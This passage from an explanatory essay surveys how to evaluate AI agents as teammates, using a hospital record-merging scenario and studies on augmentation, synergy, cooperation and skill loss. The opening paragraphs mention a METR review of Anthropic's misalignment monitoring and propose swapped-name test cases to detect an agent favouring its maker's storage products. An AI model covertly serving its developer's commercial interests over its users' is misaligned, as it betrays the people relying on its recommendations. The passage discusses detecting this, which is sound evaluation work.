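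The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change. Examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic trains its models, monitors their work inside the company and can run experiments on them. If it cannot confidently rule out misalignment, the hospital's analyst will not be able to do so by working with an agent for two weeks. But the hospital only needs to know whether the agent serves it well enough in this job, and it can limit the damage from an agent that serves it poorly by letting only people delete records.

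The hospital can also test for particular conflicts of interest. To find out whether the agent favours its maker's storage, the engineer could mix test cases into its ordinary work, using pairs of offers that are identical except that the suppliers' names are swapped. If the recommendation followed the name instead of the price and capacity, the hospital would have evidence of whose interests the agent was serving.

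## Do human-AI teams perform better, and do people keep their skills?

An agent could serve the hospital's objectives faithfully and still add little to what the engineer and the analyst could do without it. They might also add little to what the agent could do alone. To find out, evaluators need to measure how well the person alone, the AI system alone, and the two together do the same work.

### Beating the person, or beating both

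Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, while synergy requires it to beat the AI alone as well:

augmentation = team's result − person's result alone

synergy = team's result − the better of the two results alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who showed people an AI's prediction and let them make the final choice.

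| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. It helped people a lot with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong times.

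The right standard depends on whether the hospital can let the agent merge records unsupervised. If the law requires a person to approve each merged record, the agent only has to improve that person's performance, so augmentation is the right test. If the agent could work alone, the hospital should require synergy or some other benefit from keeping the analyst involved, such as fewer of the rare mistakes that do the most harm.

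### The average over hundreds of experiments

To see how often teams meet each standard, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report all three results. Because some measured accuracy and others measured speed or quality, they converted each difference to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g ≈ (team's average − comparison average) / typical spread of individual results

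On a test where individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. As with the hotel reviews, this was augmentation without synergy. The team beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

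Performance also depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, they beat the better partner by 0.19. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, possibly because creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision and then had to settle on one answer.

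These results provide little evidence about AI teammates, because the analysis mainly tests how well people take advice from a machine. The systems were mostly older, non-generative AI, and in more than 95 per cent of cases the AI gave advice and a person decided. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and they will keep adding new ones.

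| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly non-generative AI | Generative AI |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their similar pattern is good evidence that better technology has not by itself produced synergy. The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The agents' work was also checked only lightly. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI system agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include.

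The pipeline accepts only published, peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review also adds a delay, so most of its evidence must come from models that companies have since replaced. A stronger model makes augmentation easier but synergy harder, because synergy requires the team to outperform the model working alone.

Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI divided the work. This fits the argument for designing around interdependence. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. At the hospital, the finding would favour having the agent handle routine duplicates and the analyst handle families who share an address, instead of having both judge every pair.

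### Synergy without teamwork

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy appears consistently when researchers collect separate judgements from people and AI systems and combine them statistically. This method involves almost no interaction between the two. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

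A simple vote shows why. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right in:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases

If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees the agent's proposal before forming an opinion may copy it in the same way.

This complicates the case for close partnership, because for some judgements it may be best for the human and the AI to answer separately before seeing each other's answers. But voting requires separate answers to the same question. It could settle whether two records belong to one patient, but it doesn't suit moving a database, because the engineer needs to know what the agent has found during the switch before deciding what to do.

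### Experiments that leave no time to learn

Berger and colleagues think the poor average for synergy partly reflects how researchers have studied it. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded what opportunities people had to learn. In the typical study, people came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition that gave people this feedback.

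Where people received feedback, teams were slightly ahead of the better partner (0.12), and where they did not, teams were behind (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers:

| | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |

These results may mean that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and that people need to see results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the favourable figure comes from 24 comparisons and could still be zero, and none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment. A working relationship offers what these experiments left out, since the hospital's analyst could learn the agent's weaknesses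 over months if somebody tells them which merges turned out to be wrong.

Conversation with an AI may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and then others while chatting with one of two models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On their own, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. People's accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 when they worked with Llama.

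So people gained from a weaker partner, and the pairs with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone. People even improved on questions the model could not answer by itself, which they could not have done by copying. Riedl and Weidmann then examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with no conversation. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Comparing the two experiments is informative but imprecise, because they used different questions, people and AI systems.

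At least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they answered the questions alone. People whose messages showed more attention to what the model knew or needed to know got better answers from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapted to the models but not the reverse. If so, pairs can achieve synergy without the mutual adaptation that symbiotic intelligence calls for, at least on multiple-choice questions.

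### Field experiments with professionals and advertisements

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a task closer to project work than multiple-choice questions. In the study, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. They worked alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

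| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | about 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | about 8% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | about 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also did some of the work that a second person would have done. Commercial staff working alone without AI tended to propose commercial ideas, and researchers tended to propose technical ones. When they used AI, both groups proposed a more even mix.

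Once someone had AI, adding a second person raised average quality by only 0.02. Pairs with AI produced more of the very best proposals than individuals with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. A company that wants a decent idea from everyone might therefore split up its pairs, while one that needs a single outstanding idea has some reason to keep them together.

The experiment cannot show synergy because it did not test the AI writing proposals alone. A large share of participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the AI alone might have done nearly as well. People did contribute by choosing which of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. The AI users still produced better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

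Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more of a teammate's role. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's report, either with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could see the shared workspace, write and edit text, choose pictures and start a conversation, but could not submit the finished advertisement. They did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but 94.5 per cent of those with an agent worked it out.

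People with an agent each made 50 per cent more advertisements than people with a human partner. The totals work out to about 5.8 per person with an agent and 3.9 with a human partner. Two people therefore made about 7.7 between them, more than one person and an agent. The agent replaced part of a colleague's output, presumably for much less than a colleague's wages.

Raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the human pairs' pictures 0.14 points higher. The human-AI teams' advertisements also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no detectable difference in performance between the two groups. Each extra point in the text rating was associated with about 3.5 per cent more clicks, so a 0.32-point advantage would bring only about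 1 per cent more, too small a difference to detect among 7,546 clicks.

People working with an AI agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Human pairs that sent a larger share of friendly and emotional messages produced more advertisements, but in human-AI teams, the people who kept to the task produced more and better work. Friendliness towards the agent may have been a sign of something else, such as not knowing what to ask for, but the result does not support the idea that a human-AI team must build goodwill before it can work well.

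Neither experiment tested sustained teamwork. One lasted a day and the other 40 minutes, so no partner had to remember a decision from last week or find out that it no longer applied. Ju and Aral's experiment didn't include people working alone, and neither experiment included an AI working alone. Both are good evidence about what happens when people first receive a capable AI partner, which is when they know least about how to use it.

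### Counting who enables whom

A task's result does not show whether the partners depended on each other during it. Ju and Aral measured how much of the text each partner wrote, but two people can each write half an advertisement without reading the other's half. Victor and Blackburn's index relies on estimated scores. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) count the help partners actually give each other.

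They used *Overcooked*, in which two players make onion soup. A player fetches three onions, puts them in a pot, waits for them to cook, then collects a dish, fills it and delivers it. In one kitchen, a counter divides the players and neither can finish a soup without the other. In another, either player can make a soup alone, but passing onions across the middle counter saves walking around it.

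Biswas and colleagues describe each action in the style of STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, with two lists:

- pre(a): what has to be true before action a is possible
- add(a): what becomes true because of action a

One player's action enables another's when:

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's later action)

The symbol ⊆ means that the receiver's action requires everything the giver's action makes true. For example, if one player puts an onion on the counter, that makes "onion on counter" true. Picking up the onion requires this condition, so if the other player picks it up, the two actions form an interdependent pair.

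Some of these exchanges are pointless, since players could pass the same onion back and forth. The measure therefore counts a pair as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup the team was trying to make. The onion also must not return to the giver in the same state or go to a receiver who has already held it in that state.

The same method would work at the hospital. An exchange counts as constructive if the agent flags a doubtful date, the analyst corrects it, and the corrected date reaches the final database. It counts as a loop if the analyst rejects a merge and the agent proposes it again unchanged. If the agent flags 40 dates and the analyst acts on 30, the hospital knows that a quarter of the agent's requests for help led to no action, which the accuracy of the finished database would not show.

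### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues tested four well-known kinds of agent that other researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar partners. All four had learned by playing with a range of simulated partners, mainly to score well in the game. In the main study, 31 students played with the agents.

| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive exchanges | Score, cooperation required | Constructive exchanges |
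|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 57 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 44 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 61 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 35 | 7.1 |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams rarely cooperated, and those that cooperated more scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match). A team of two copies of COLE and a team of two copies of HSP both scored 120 there, though one team made about ten constructive exchanges and the other about two. Where cooperation was required, the correlation was 0.81, but this is less impressive than it sounds because no team in that kitchen could serve a soup without passing something across the counter.

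The students did try to cooperate, but in the optional kitchen the agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of their partners' offers, compared with about 40 per cent in the other kitchen. Those figures may be too high, because the measure counts any onion left on the counter as an offer, and a student may have put one down just to free their hands. But when a scripted partner always passed onions deliberately, COLE still ignored 89 per cent of its offers, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them.

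Low interdependence isn't a failure in itself. If two players can each make soup efficiently, passing onions only adds chances to go wrong, and three team members who spend two days on separate preparations at the hospital are using their time well. The measure also leaves out some useful cooperation. It covers sequential and reciprocal interdependence but not pooled work, and a player who steps aside to let the other pass would get no credit. Biswas and colleagues' own trial of a remedy points the same way. They retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive exchanges:

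reward = game score + 0.3 × constructive exchanges

The agents learned to cooperate more, but their scores stayed about the same.

A team can score well even if the agent would be little help when its partner needed it. COLE's teams had the best scores by a wide margin in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but HSP's did slightly better where it was required. With so few students, the order could easily change, but a hospital that chose its agent by the optional-kitchen score would still be guessing how well it worked when cooperation was required. A team may also score well because the person is doing most of the work or compensating for the agent. And a partner whose offers go unanswered will probably stop making them, even when they matter.

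The hospital could therefore accept low interdependence in ordinary work and separately test cases that need more. In a rehearsal, the engineer could hand the agent a half-finished export and see whether the agent continues it or starts over.

### What people lose when AI does the work

All these experiments treat the person's ability as fixed, but it changes over a long partnership. Tong lists gradual skill loss among the reasons human-AI teams fail. The large syntheses cannot test for such changes, and Vaccaro and colleagues state that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The evidence comes from a few separate studies of students, programmers and doctors.

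The clearest warning about learning comes from a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes, then took an exam without AI.

| Compared with students who had no AI | During practice | In the exam |
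|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

The tutoring version had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give the answer away. Both groups used the same underlying model, so the difference in what students remembered came mostly from the design of the help. Students using the tutoring version did more than twice as well in practice, but in the exam it only prevented harm and produced no gain, so performance with AI was a poor guide to learning.

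Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant's users finished about two minutes faster on average, which could be chance. Some people who used it to ask about concepts, or to explain the code it had written, did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. Those who handed over the whole task did much worse, and those who repeatedly had the assistant debug their code did worst. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored well may have done so because they were keener to learn.

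Students and newcomers are failing to gain a skill. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose one they already have comes from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

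| Procedures | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 25.3% |

In the later period, doctors found more with AI than without it, but less than the same doctors had found on their own a few months earlier. Data from the later period alone would therefore suggest augmentation. This was not a controlled experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, but they usually compare procedures with and without AI over the same period, so they could miss a decline in the doctors' unaided ability.

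The table also shows a weakness in the definitions of augmentation and synergy. Both compare the team's performance with the person's current performance alone, so a system's score could rise because it had made its users less capable. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent has helped should measure its staff's performance before introducing it.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill matters less if nobody will need it again. Licklider wanted computers to take over the plotting and calculating that filled most of his working day, and few people would mind if he forgot how to plot a graph by hand. At the hospital, the analyst can safely forget the commands for exporting a table, as long as someone else knows them. Losing the ability to tell a father's record from his son's would matter more, because the analyst uses it to check the agent and would need it to take over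 from the agent.

However, the ability to check this work is hard to separate from experience of doing it. The analyst probably learned to recognise relatives by merging thousands of records by hand, and an analyst hired next year may never do that. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that staff who rarely developed products, working alone with AI, did about as well as pairs that included someone with more experience. They leave open whether such staff gain expertise themselves or only rely on the AI's. A new analyst who only relied on the agent's expertise would be unable to tell its mistakes from its correct work.

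The studies suggest some ways to preserve skills. An agent can give a trainee a hint before it gives an answer, as the tutoring version did. It can also explain the merges it makes, although the evidence on feedback suggests that explanations help most when people also find out which merges were right. Experienced staff need regular practice without the agent, like the periods of manual monitoring in Lee and See's flight simulation. Nobody has yet tested these measures on people who have worked with a capable agent for years, and each measure uses up some of the time the agent saves.

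### A contribution that shrinks each month

Skill loss matters especially for symbiosis because the partnership depends on each side supplying something that the other lacks. Suppose the hospital keeps the agent after the migration to merge new duplicates. As in the earlier example, 70 per cent of pairs are routine, and the agent gets 80 per cent of those right and 50 per cent of the exceptions. The analyst recognises every exception and decides it personally, so:

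team's accuracy = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × analyst's accuracy on exceptions

The agent alone is right 71 per cent of the time.

| Analyst's accuracy on exceptions | Team's accuracy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75.5% | 4.5 points |
| 60% | 74% | 3 points |
| 55% | 72.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 71% | 0 |

If the analyst lost one percentage point a month through lack of practice, the synergy would disappear in 15 months. It would probably disappear sooner, because an analyst who was getting worse at judging exceptions would also get worse at recognising them. The team's accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points a month, which might be too slow for anyone to notice.

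Synergy would also disappear if the agent improved. If its accuracy on exceptions rose to 65 per cent while the analyst's stayed the same, the agent alone would reach 75.5 per cent and the analyst would again add nothing. This would be a success for the hospital and a reason to move to supervised delegation, whereas the other case would leave it with 71 per cent accuracy and nobody able to do better. Synergy is zero in both cases, so the hospital has to track the analyst and the agent separately to know which has happened.

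The hospital could have the analyst decide a random 20 pairs a week before seeing the agent's proposals, and then show both the analyst and the agent the correct answers. This would keep the two judgements independent, give the analyst practice and feedback, and measure each partner alone, but it would be slow to detect a change. After ten weeks the hospital would have 200 pairs, about 60 of them exceptions. An accuracy of 65 per cent on 60 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the hospital could detect a fall to 50 per cent but not a fall of a few points. Including more exceptions would narrow the margin and give the analyst more practice at the work where the agent still needs help.
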